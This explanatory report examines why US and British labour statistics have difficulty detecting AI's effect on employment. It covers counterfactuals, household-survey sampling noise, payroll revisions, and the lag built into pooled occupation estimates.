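# Why official labour statistics struggle to measure the effect of a specific technology on employment

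## What labour statistics count, and what an effect of a technology is

Labour statistics are the regular estimates that governments publish of how many people have jobs, in which industries and occupations, at what pay, and how many people are looking for work. In the United States, most of them come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau, which survey households and employers and draw on tax records. Both agencies rarely change their categories, so that users can compare one year with another, and none of the categories is a technology. Anyone can look up roughly how many people work in insurance, or as insurance clerks, but economists have to infer how many clerks' jobs a piece of software removed and how many jobs it created elsewhere.

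Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this a practical problem because people use it at work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that 28% of US employees use AI at least weekly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17% and 20% of businesses used it from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees did. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the Bureau's six latest surveys and found that about 41% of those large firms used AI by early October.

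The official employment series contain no clear break. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). A 2026 review by the think tank Brookings found that the mix of occupations had changed over the previous three years at about the same pace as after 1984, when commercial computers spread, and after 1996, when the commercial internet did. The pace did not increase after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2026, Yale University's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

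Studies of narrower groups disagree. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks are closer to what AI can do, especially among the young. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no statistically significant jump in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026. These results can both be right. Kaymak compared occupations, while Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who have no degree, and a rise confined to some occupations could easily disappear in an average over all graduates. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, think AI matters, but they attribute about half of the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs to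 workers in less exposed occupations.

Surveying executives does not help much either. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of the firms used AI, a far higher share than the Census Bureau found with a different sample and different questions. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their own firm's employment over the past three years.

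### The effect is a difference from something nobody observed

To say that a technology cost jobs is to compare two numbers, and statisticians can count only one of them. That one is employment on some date. The other is the employment there would have been on the same date without the technology, which economists call the counterfactual. The effect is the difference:

effect of the technology = observed employment − counterfactual employment

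Suppose official statistics count 100,000 bookkeepers in a small country in 2022 and 104,000 in 2026, a rise of 4,000. If new businesses were opening so fast that firms would have employed 110,000 bookkeepers by 2026 without AI software, the effect of the software was a loss of 6,000 jobs, even though the occupation grew. If business was slower and firms would otherwise have employed only 101,000, the effect was a gain of 3,000 jobs, perhaps because cheaper bookkeeping brought in customers who used to do without it. The published figures are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which effect the software had.

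So every estimate of AI's effect includes a guess, stated or not, about what employment would have been without AI. One way to guess is to extend an earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports one such estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

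The line is also sensitive to small changes in assumed growth. If the underlying growth of white-collar work had slowed by just 0.2 percentage points a year since 2019, for reasons unrelated to AI, the line would end nearly half a million jobs lower and the shortfall would be almost a third smaller.

Another way is to estimate the counterfactual from workers whom the technology should affect less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did this with records from ADP, a payroll company. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Had the first group kept pace with the second, its employment would be at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%. The paper's headline figure is the resulting shortfall of 19% (1 − 0.89/1.10).

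Attributing the whole difference to AI assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown alike. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their findings descriptive, and note that the two sets of occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. They also found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy in the same records.

### From a tool to a statistic

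Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that reads claims. Several things must happen before that purchase can change a published employment figure, and official data record some of them much better than others.

The purchase shows up in the data if the company is in the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), in which the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks about their business, including whether they used AI. The main AI question is yes-or-no, so a company that has rebuilt its claims department with AI gives the same answer as one whose manager occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot. The Bureau has also begun to publish some figures on workers' own AI use, which CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reported in August 2026.

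Then the clerks stop typing in details and spend their days on disputed claims. They keep their job title and occupation code, so the count of clerks does not change. The U.S. Census Bureau did ask firms about this kind of change in the AI supplement to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025). It asked whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large, and whether AI raised, lowered or did not change the firm's total employment. It did not ask which occupations did the tasks or how old the workers were.

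The insurer may well sack nobody and instead not replace clerks who leave. BLS counts hires and separations each month in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), but by industry, so a fall in the hiring of clerks is combined with any change in the hiring of actuaries and sales agents. Records of dismissals miss the fall altogether. People don't claim unemployment benefits for a job they never got, and graduates with no recent employment are often ineligible anyway.

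This matters because the adjustment seems to be happening in hiring. Kaymak found that workers in exposed occupations are not losing jobs faster but are taking longer to find new ones, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors trace the decline among the young mainly to reduced hiring. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, likewise attribute almost all of the recent rise in US unemployment to people leaving unemployment more slowly. But hiring can fall for many reasons, and employers who are merely cautious would produce the same pattern.

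The would-be clerk may take a job at a hospital's admissions desk, in which case total employment does not change. If she gives up looking, she drops out of the official unemployment rate, which covers only people who have searched for work in the past month. When Fairlie and Wu added back those who said they wanted a job, the unemployment rate of recent graduates was nearly two percentage points higher, though even this wider rate showed no significant rise in summer 2026. Her move can also distort researchers' comparisons between workers who are more and less exposed to AI. If the hospital job counts as less exposed, her switch takes one worker from the exposed group and adds one to the group meant to represent employment without AI, so the gap between the two overstates the jobs lost.

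Last, customers may respond to cheaper and quicker service. If the system lets each clerk handle 25% more claims, work that took 100 clerks now takes 80. But if the better service brings in 25% more claims, the insurer needs 100 clerks again, and if it brings in 40% more, it needs 112. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors point out that higher productivity can reduce or increase employment, depending among other things on how strongly demand for the product responds. In BTOS the Census Bureau asks firms whether demand for their products rose or fell, but not why.

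Some of the response takes place at other companies. A rival insurer that never bought an AI system may lose customers and cut clerks, and its managers would truthfully report that they use no AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, argues that even honest employers cannot report the whole effect, because a firm's employment depends on the technology choices of its customers, suppliers and competitors as well as its own.

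### The main American sources

In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) reviewed the federal data sources relevant to AI and jobs and judged them fragmented, often late and hard to link. The seven most important are BTOS, JOLTS, the Current Population Survey (CPS), the Current Employment Statistics (CES), the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW) and the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme (LEHD).

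| Source | Who is asked | Occupation | Age | Technology use | Frequency and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household survey (CPS) | A sample of households | Yes | Yes | Not in the monthly figures | Monthly; early the next month |
| Payroll survey (CES) | A sample of employers | No, industry only | No | No | Monthly; less than a month |
| Occupation survey (OEWS) | Hundreds of thousands of employers | Yes | No | No | Yearly; about six months, and each estimate pools three years of answers |
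| QCEW | Nearly all employers, through their unemployment insurance tax filings | No, industry only | No | No | Quarterly; several months |
| JOLTS | About 16,000 workplaces | No, industry only | No | No | Monthly; about a month behind the payroll survey |
| LEHD | Employers, through the wage records they send to states | No, industry only | Yes | No | Quarterly; four to six months |
| BTOS | About 200,000 businesses in each round | No | No | Yes | Every two weeks; a few days after each round closes |

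No row in the table has a yes for all three of occupation, age and technology use. The household survey comes closest for workers, and BTOS is the only one of the seven with regular figures on AI, but the first samples people and the second samples firms, and the two samples are separate. Early figures are also revised. When BLS published the payroll figure for October 2026, it raised its August and September figures by a combined 84,000 jobs, about half of October's gain. Turnover figures come out later than payroll figures. *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)* (Berger, 2026) could use September's jobs report but only August's JOLTS.

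The Census Bureau runs both BTOS and LEHD, but Beech reports that it does not link them, so a firm's answer about AI cannot be compared with what happened to its workers. The Congressional Research Service says that Census surveys *can* be linked to businesses' employment histories. Presumably a research project with access to confidential records could link the two, but the Bureau does not publish the linked data. Even fully linked data would not show workers' occupations, because LEHD does not include them.

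The ideal dataset would record every job in the country each month, with the worker's occupation and age and the employer's use of the technology. Monthly figures would let researchers see whether a change came before or after the employer adopted AI. With data on occupation and age, they could also distinguish clerks from actuaries, and new recruits from the experienced workers they used to learn from.

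Even the ideal dataset would not contain the counterfactual. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found more use among younger and more productive firms, which might well have hired differently from other firms even without it. The ideal dataset would allow far better comparisons, and each real source falls short of it in a different way.

### Four terms

Sampling error is the difference between the result from a sample and the result from surveying everyone, which arises because chance decides who is in the sample. It grows as the group gets smaller. A survey can therefore give a good national unemployment rate but a nearly useless one for 23-year-old bookkeepers.

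Benchmarking means correcting a quick, partial estimate to match a slower, more complete count. BLS does this to the payroll survey once a year, using the tax filings behind QCEW. Estimates for recent months are provisional until the next benchmark.

An occupation's exposure score measures how far AI could do its tasks, or is already helping to do them, not whether anyone has lost a job. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), BLS sorts 831 occupations into four levels and warns that a category is "not a forecast of employment growth or decline".

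Adoption is the actual use of a technology by a firm or a worker. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between occupations. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

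## Household surveys: how sampling noise hides small effects

Of the seven American sources, only the household survey (CPS) gives a worker's occupation and age every month, so researchers looking for an effect of AI tend to start there. But its sample soon becomes small when they divide it by occupation, and smaller still when they also divide it by age.

### From an interview to a national figure

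Each month the Census Bureau tries to interview about 60,000 households for BLS. According to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, an interviewer normally visits in person the first time and then telephones, and one household member can answer for the others. The questions cover one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. Anyone who did any paid work that week counts as employed. Someone who did none counts as unemployed only if they could have started a job and had looked for one in the previous four weeks, with an exception for people waiting to return from a layoff.

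Interviewers contact each household for four months in a row, stop for eight, and then contact it for another four. Up to three-quarters of the households in one month's sample were therefore also in the previous month's, so researchers can track whether the same person finds or loses a job.

Census Bureau staff assign occupation codes based on respondents' descriptions of the jobs, and they sometimes choose the wrong code. Unemployed people get the code of their last job, but those who have never worked have no code, so they drop out of any comparison between occupations. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports 778,000 of these new entrants in October 2026, 11% of the unemployed.

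In the last step, weighting, statisticians scale up the answers to match separate estimates of the population. One respondent now stands for about 3,500 people, compared with 2,100 twenty years ago, according to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). The sample is no bigger than in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%. Fewer than 50 changed answers can move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

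Fewer households also respond to the survey. The response rate fell from 87% in 2015 to 69% in 2025, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Then the federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Interviewers collected no October data, even after the shutdown ended, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2025), and only 64.0% of households responded in November. There are therefore no household figures for October 2025 or for the fourth quarter as a whole, and October 2026 cannot be compared with the same month a year earlier.

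The response rate had partly recovered by February 2026, to about three percentage points below its September level. But in *More than Missing Data*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, Miller and Pitts (2026) found that this recovery came from households that had joined the survey before the shutdown. They could observe 13 response rates for households that joined afterwards, and 12 of these were below trend. The households that joined before the shutdown will all have left the sample by January 2027, so the overall rate may fall again.

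### The smallest change a sample can reveal

The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's sampling error. For a proportion p from a sample of n people it is:

standard error = √(D × p × (1 − p) / n)

D is the design effect, the factor by which the survey's design multiplies the variance compared with a simple random sample. It is usually above 1 in household surveys, partly because people in the same household or neighbourhood tend to be similar.

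An occupation with 200 respondents in the sample represents about 700,000 workers, at 3,500 people per respondent. The full sample has about 79,000 people aged 16 and over, so the occupation's share is 0.25%. With D set to 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.018 percentage points, or 7% of that share. For small groups, the relative error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which here is 1/√200, or 7%.

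Measuring a change requires a second month, far enough from the first that no household is in both. Both estimates contain noise, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single month, or about 10%. At the conventional 5% level, a change is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 20%. But if employment in the occupation really fell by 20%, the estimated fall would be too small to be significant about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a real change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8. This minimum detectable effect is 28% for the 200 respondents, or nearly 200,000 jobs, and 56% for 50 respondents.

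These figures are optimistic because they assume D is 1. *Changes in selected labor force indicators with a statistical significance test* lists the smallest change BLS treats as significant for each of its main series. The threshold for a 12-month change in the unemployment rate implies a D of about 1.6. If D were the same for occupations, which is only a guess, the 28% would become 35%. Consecutive months are easier to compare because most of the households are the same, so much of the noise cancels. This helps more with measuring a sudden shock than with measuring a technology that spreads over years.

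BLS uses a looser standard, a 10% test with no allowance for power, but changes must still be large to pass it. In September 2025 the unemployment rate had to move by 0.21 percentage points in a month to count as significant. Under the stricter rule of 2.8 standard errors, it would have had to move by about 0.36 points, or about 600,000 people. The household survey recorded 463,000 more people in work in October 2026 than in September, but a rise must be about 650,000 for BLS to call it significant. Figures for small groups can jump for no obvious reason. The unemployment rate of people without a high-school diploma fell from 5.5% in June 2026 to 4.3% in September, then rose to 5.8% in October.

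BLS expects the noise to get worse. GAO reports that BLS relaxed its precision requirement in April 2025, so the survey now has to be precise enough for a monthly change of 0.3 percentage points in the unemployment rate to be statistically significant, rather than 0.2.

### What pooling months gains and costs

The usual remedy is to average several months. If every interview were with a new person, pooling twelve months would divide the sampling error by √12, or about 3.5. But interviewers return to the same households, so the error falls by less. Over twelve months they reach only a little more than three times as many households as in one month, and a woman who was a bookkeeper in March and still is in April adds almost no new information about bookkeepers.

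The table applies this to the occupation with 200 respondents a month, comparing two separate periods with D = 1. The true figure lies between those in the two columns, probably nearer the right-hand one, since most people keep their occupation from month to month.

| Months pooled in each period | Smallest detectable change if every interview were with a new person | Smallest detectable change if nobody changed occupation between interviews |
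|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 3 | 16% | 25% |
| 12 | 8% | 16% |

Pooling also delays measurement. If the occupation loses a fifth of its jobs at the start of July, the average for that calendar year falls by only a tenth, because half of its months came before the loss. The full fall appears in the average for July to the following June, a year after it happened. Even changes in the national unemployment rate now take longer to establish. BLS says a change of 0.18 percentage points took one month of data to establish twenty years ago and now takes two.

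### A comparison of exposed and unexposed workers

In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a study for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. They scored occupations by how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude, and attached the scores to respondents in the household survey. They then compared unemployment rates from 2016 onwards between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% whose score was zero. This difference-in-differences design looks at whether the gap between the groups changed after ChatGPT's release, because the technology can't have caused a gap that was already there.

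Unemployment among exposed workers rose very slightly relative to unexposed workers, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The smallest relative rise the study could have detected was estimated at about one percentage point. That is respectable for a survey of this size, but in a quarter of the American labour force, about 43 million people, one point is more than 400,000 workers. The two groups also differ a good deal. Exposed workers earned 47% more and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree, and unexposed workers lost far more work during the pandemic.

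Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat as well. But young people who can't find a first job have no occupation code, and some stop looking, so Massenkoff and McCrory also used the repeat interviews to count how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month. Entry into unexposed occupations held steady at about 2% a month. Entry into the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the average rate since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022. There was no such fall for workers over 25.

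Massenkoff and McCrory describe the 14% fall as just barely significant. About 17 million Americans are aged 22 to 25, so the sample includes some 5,000 of them, and researchers can follow at most three-quarters of those from one month to the next. At a rate of 2%, fewer than 100 of them start jobs each month, and a fall of half a percentage point is about 20 people. A few respondents who described the same job differently in two interviews would affect the estimate. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that the missing recruits may have stayed in their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school.

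McCrory updated the analysis in July 2026 with newer data. He again found that unemployment had not risen more among exposed workers than among others, and that hiring of young people had softened (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why...*). Kaymak did find a larger rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, but he ranked occupations by what AI *can* do, whereas the Anthropic study also considered what people use it for.

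### An index of how fast the mix of jobs changes

The Budget Lab at Yale University uses the household survey in a different way. Its researchers ask how much the whole mix of occupations has changed since a starting date, and they measure this with a dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |share now − share at the start|

If clerks, carers and drivers went from 50%, 30% and 20% of workers to 46%, 33% and 21%, their shares changed by 4, 3 and 1 percentage points. The index is half the sum of these changes, or 4, which means 4% of workers would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix.

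Yale Budget Lab researchers wrote for Brookings that large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the occupations most at risk. In October 2025 they found the mix of occupations changing somewhat faster than in the past, but this had begun before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports similar results for June 2026, with the turnover of occupations stable among highly exposed jobs. The lab still found no clear link to AI in October 2026.

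An index like this is above zero even if the true mix of occupations stays the same. The sample will show some shares a little too high and others a little too low, and since the formula ignores the sign of each change, these errors add up instead of cancelling. If the 47,000 or so employed respondents in a month were spread evenly over 500 occupations, noise alone would produce an average index of nearly 6 between two separate months. With 22 broad groups, it would be about 1.2. Averaging months lowers both figures. Falling response rates raise them, by about a sixth as the rate goes from 90% to 67%, so some of the slightly faster change since 2021 could be noise. Noise also makes the index rise over the first few months, as households from the starting sample leave the survey, and this can look like a trend.

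The index can also miss real changes in employment. If an occupation with 0.5% of all workers loses half of them to other occupations, the index rises by 0.25, far less than the noise. If employers replace junior programmers with senior ones, the index does not change at all.

### Two ways to read a null result

The null results above, meaning estimates too close to zero to tell apart from no effect, do suggest that no large shock has happened yet. If the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, Massenkoff and McCrory calculate, unemployment in the exposed quarter would go from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. A white-collar version of the 2007–09 recession would double the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%, a rise three times the smallest they can detect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%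 within one to five years. A rise that large would be visible in the national rate without comparing occupations, and with that rate at 4.1%, it has not happened yet.

A smaller effect, or one concentrated in a small group, could still exist. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of the jobs in exposed occupations, and employers have cut those jobs by 19%, the shortfall that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated from payroll records. The cut would equal 1.5% of all jobs in those occupations. If half of the young people affected were recorded as unemployed with an exposed occupation, the unemployment rate for exposed occupations would rise by about three-quarters of a percentage point, which the Anthropic design would probably miss. Many would be looking for a first job and have no occupation code, so the measured rise would be even smaller.

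So a null result from the household survey is best read as an upper limit on the effect. Massenkoff and McCrory's null result rules out a relative rise in unemployment of much more than a percentage point, but it is weak evidence against the smaller effect that other researchers think they have found among young people.

### When the population estimate changes

Like sampling error, revisions to the population controls (the population estimates behind the survey weights) can move the household figures. The Census Bureau updates these controls once a year, and BLS normally introduces them with the January data. If the new estimate is higher, each respondent represents more people, and measured employment jumps even if nobody has been hired.

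Between November 2024 and November 2025, the household survey's count of employed people rose by 2.6 million. About 2.1 million of that came in the three months to February 2025, which include the January update to the survey's population estimates. The estimated adult population rose by 3.4 million in those three months, then by about 200,000 a month. The share of adults in work fell by 0.2 points between the two Novembers, so the higher count could have given a false impression of strong hiring. According to GAO, out-of-date population information had caused the survey to understate employment. The government shutdown delayed the next update, which BLS applied in its February 2026 report, revising the January figures to match.

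An occupation's head count can therefore rise by a percent or more in January for reasons unrelated to its employers. The revision affects rates and shares much less, which is one reason to prefer the kind of measure that Anthropic and Yale use. But shares also move if the revision adds people, such as recent immigrants, who are concentrated in certain occupations.

### Britain's Labour Force Survey

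Response rates have fallen much further in Britain, where the Labour Force Survey interviews a household five times, three months apart. The rate fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, as City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation* reported. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, suspended publication of its figures from October 2023 to February 2024, so there was no usable household survey in those months for studying whether AI had affected British jobs. The figures later lost their status as accredited official statistics.

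ONS has since raised the payments to respondents, hired more interviewers and approached more households. In a review of the survey's quality, ONS (2026) counted 80,078 responses for January to March 2026, up from about 44,000 at the low point in 2023 and not far below the level of late 2019. But in its performance report for the same quarter, ONS (2026) reported a response rate of only 25.5%, so the sample has recovered largely because interviewers approached more households.

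About one in seven of the 80,078 responses were carried forward from an earlier interview. ONS may do this when it can't interview a household that took part before, so a clerk who has lost her job in the meantime still counts as employed. This happened more often in May and the first half of June 2026, when a staffing error left too few telephone interviewers. ONS simulated the effect 10,000 times for each of three earlier periods and found that the headline rates rarely moved by more than 0.1 points. But carried-forward answers bias the survey towards showing no recent change. The people who drop out are also disproportionately in their twenties or unemployed, the groups in which an early effect of AI seems most likely.

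Consecutive months of the British survey have no households in common, so the ONS uses three-month averages for its headline figures. Even these are imprecise for young people. The employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds in March to May 2026 was 58.4%, plus or minus 1.45 percentage points, so the rate would have to change by nearly three points between two separate samples before a researcher could expect to detect it.

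ONS is building an online-first replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, and hopes to switch to it in November 2027. The new survey was not ready in July 2026, and *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) lists the industry and occupation data among the problems still to solve.

The United States is heading the same way, and BLS cites the British experience as a reason for care. People may answer questions about job searches differently on a screen than they do to an interviewer, which would make unemployment appear to change when only the questionnaire had. BLS warns that users could not tell this effect from a real change in the labour market unless the two methods ran side by side. It wants to run a web version beside the existing survey for about 18 months before merging the two, with 45,000 households a month at a cost of about $60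 million a year.

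## Employer surveys and tax records: what they leave out and how late they arrive

Household interviews record each worker's age and occupation but reach too few workers. By contrast, the employers in the payroll survey (CES) account for about 26% of American jobs, and the tax filings behind QCEW cover about 97%, according to GAO. The payroll survey therefore has much less sampling error than the household survey, and QCEW has none. But neither employer source records workers' ages or occupations, and the most complete figures take the longest to come out.

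### One lost job, with dates

Suppose an insurer installs an AI system that reads claims, then dismisses a 23-year-old clerk on May 20, 2026 and abolishes her post. The payroll survey counts the people employers paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. She was still at work on May 12, so her job was included when BLS (2026) announced on June 5 that employment had risen by 172,000 in May. The loss could first appear in the June figures, published a month later, as one job fewer in insurance.

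An insurer's job cuts are counted directly in the monthly payroll estimate only if the insurer is in the survey sample and replies in time. The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) puts the sample at about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. In 2024, about 60% of answers had arrived by the first release and about 90% by the third, which is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each month's figure twice. If the insurer is outside the sample, the estimate falls only if similar employers in the sample have also cut jobs.

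The table shows what happens to the job in later releases. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, listed December 2 as the release date for the second-quarter QCEW. Dates from 2027 onwards are estimates based on the agencies' usual calendars.

| Date | Figures | What has happened to the clerk's job |
|---|---|---|
| June 5, 2026 | Payroll survey for May | Still in the total |
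| Early July 2026 | Payroll survey for June | One job fewer in insurance, if the insurer is in the sample and replies |
| August and September 2026 | June figures, revised twice | The same, with late replies added |
| December 2, 2026 | QCEW for April to June | One job fewer in insurance, in a nearly complete count |
| Early 2027 | LEHD for April to June | One worker fewer aged 22 to 24 in insurance |
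| February 2027 | Payroll survey, benchmarked to March 2026 | BLS revises June 2026 again, but with a benchmark from before the loss |
| February 2028 | Payroll survey, benchmarked to March 2027 | The first benchmark that reflects the loss |
| Spring 2028 | Occupation survey for May 2027 | One clerk fewer in two of the six rounds of answers that BLS pools |
| Spring 2030 | Occupation survey for May 2029 | One clerk fewer in all six rounds |

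Beech puts the delay of the LEHD data at four to six months, but it can be longer. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used the release for the third quarter of 2026, and its data ended with the fourth quarter of 2025. When the Census Bureau announced its release for the fourth quarter of 2025, it highlighted a national hiring figure for the third quarter of 2024.

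Until 2028, every figure in the table gives the loss by industry. An industry is defined by what the employer sells, so firms can move work between industries without changing the work itself. If the insurer pays a staffing agency to handle claims, the insurance industry loses a job and the employment services industry gains one. The Congressional Research Service notes that American manufacturers contracted out so much production work in the 1990s that production jobs in manufacturing rose or fell depending on whether that work was counted.

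### Why a revision can be larger than the effect

The payroll figure for a single month can be revised substantially. BLS first reported that employers had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then revised the gain to 157,000 and later to 236,000. In February 2024, benchmarking to the tax records lowered it to 184,000, and a year later benchmarking lowered it again to 148,000. Even before benchmarking, an estimate of monthly job growth has a margin of error of about 130,000.

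In February 2026, BLS published its latest final benchmark revision, which cut its count of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5% (*CES Benchmark Announcement*, 2026). The average revision over the previous ten years was 0.2%. BLS had earlier estimated the cut at 911,000 (*Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, 2025). Some reports, including Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* (2026), give a seasonally adjusted figure of 898,000.

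An error of 862,000 jobs over the year to March 2025 averages about 72,000 a month. If AI had removed 200,000 jobs at a steady pace in that year, the loss would have been about 17,000 a month. That is less than a quarter of the average monthly error that BLS later corrected, and about an eighth of the margin of error for a single month. No one could have detected an effect of that size in the monthly figures as they were published.

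Part of the error comes from firms that open or close. BLS cannot sample a new firm until it appears in the tax records, so it uses a statistical model based on past data to estimate the jobs that openings and closures add or remove. The model works well in stable periods but can fail when conditions change suddenly, as in the 2007–09 recession. BLS adjusted it in February 2026. If AI made it much easier to start a firm, or drove more firms out of business, the model would probably miss some of the resulting change in jobs until the next benchmark.

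The newest preliminary revision, published on August 28, 2026 in BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026), is far smaller, at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%, for March 2026. BLS will publish the final figure in February 2027. The total is small because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. The payroll survey had counted about 155,000 too many jobs in retail and 135,000 too few in transport and warehousing. In information, the sector that includes software publishers, it had counted 87,000 too few, or 3%. If AI were removing 1% of that sector's jobs a year, the survey's error for one year would have been three times as large as the effect.

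After benchmarking the survey to tax records, economists know fairly precisely how many jobs there are in the information sector, but still not which occupations those jobs are in.

### Three years of answers in each occupation estimate

For data on occupations, researchers have to use the occupation survey (OEWS). Each May and November, BLS and the states ask between 186,000 and 189,000 workplaces how many people they employ in each occupation and what they pay them. Each year's estimates combine the latest six rounds. According to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the May 2025 estimates drew on a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces with 55% of all jobs, and about two-thirds of them replied. BLS normally publishes in late March or early April, but the 2025 shutdown delayed these estimates until May 15, 2026.

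Pooling lets BLS publish figures for some 830 occupations, many of them small, and survey the largest workplaces only once every three years. If the insurer answered in May 2026, a week before it dismissed the clerk, BLS would not survey it again until about May 2029. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

Now suppose that an occupation of 100,000 people loses 10% of its jobs at once, in the summer of 2026, and then stays at 90,000. If BLS simply averaged the six panels, its estimates would be:

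| Estimate for | Panels before the loss | Panels after the loss | Estimated employment | Fall from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 6 | 0 | 100,000 | 0% |
| May 2027 | 4 | 2 | 96,700 | 3.3% |
| May 2028 | 2 | 4 | 93,300 | 6.7% |
| May 2029 | 0 | 6 | 90,000 | 10% |

A sudden loss would look like a steady decline of about 3,300 jobs a year. If the occupation would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, its estimated size would barely have fallen in May 2027.

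Since the May 2021 estimates, BLS has used a method called MB3 instead of a plain average. MB3 builds on *Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program*, by Dey, Piccone and Miller. For every workplace that did not answer or was not in the sample, BLS finds about ten similar ones that did answer, matching them on industry, area, ownership, size and panel. It uses their staffing patterns (the share of workers in each occupation) to estimate the missing pattern. It then takes each workplace's total employment from QCEW, averaging the figures for the latest May and the November before it.

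So the totals are recent, but some of the staffing patterns are up to two and a half years old. Suppose all 100,000 people in the example are clerks in an insurance industry with a million employees, and the industry cuts 10,000 clerks and no one else. The tax records would lower the industry's total to 990,000 straight away. But in the estimates for May 2027, four panels would still show clerks as 10% of the workforce and two would show them as 9.1%. The average is 9.7%, and 9.7% of 990,000 is 96,000. The estimated fall would be 4% in the first year, 7% in the second and 10% in the third, only slightly faster than with a plain average. (Recent panels may count for more in the matching, in which case it would be faster still.)

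The 2027 estimate would also allocate the other 6,000 lost jobs to occupations that had lost none, such as underwriters and programmers. A researcher who compared clerks with their colleagues would therefore underestimate the effect, because the clerks' losses would look too small and their colleagues would appear to have lost jobs too. If the insurers had cut every occupation by 10%, the full fall would appear at once. MB3 reflects a shrinking industry quickly but is slow to reflect a change in the industry's mix of occupations, which is the change people expect from AI.

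BLS explains in its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* that the method assumes staffing patterns change slowly. If they do not, the estimates "represent a moving average of staffing patterns over the three-year period". BLS does not encourage using the figures as a time series. The Congressional Research Service advises measuring changes only over three-year spans, so that the two estimates share no survey panels, but this still compares two averages. The newest estimates, for May 2025, include answers for November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that month. The first estimates based entirely on later answers will be those for May 2026, due in spring 2027.

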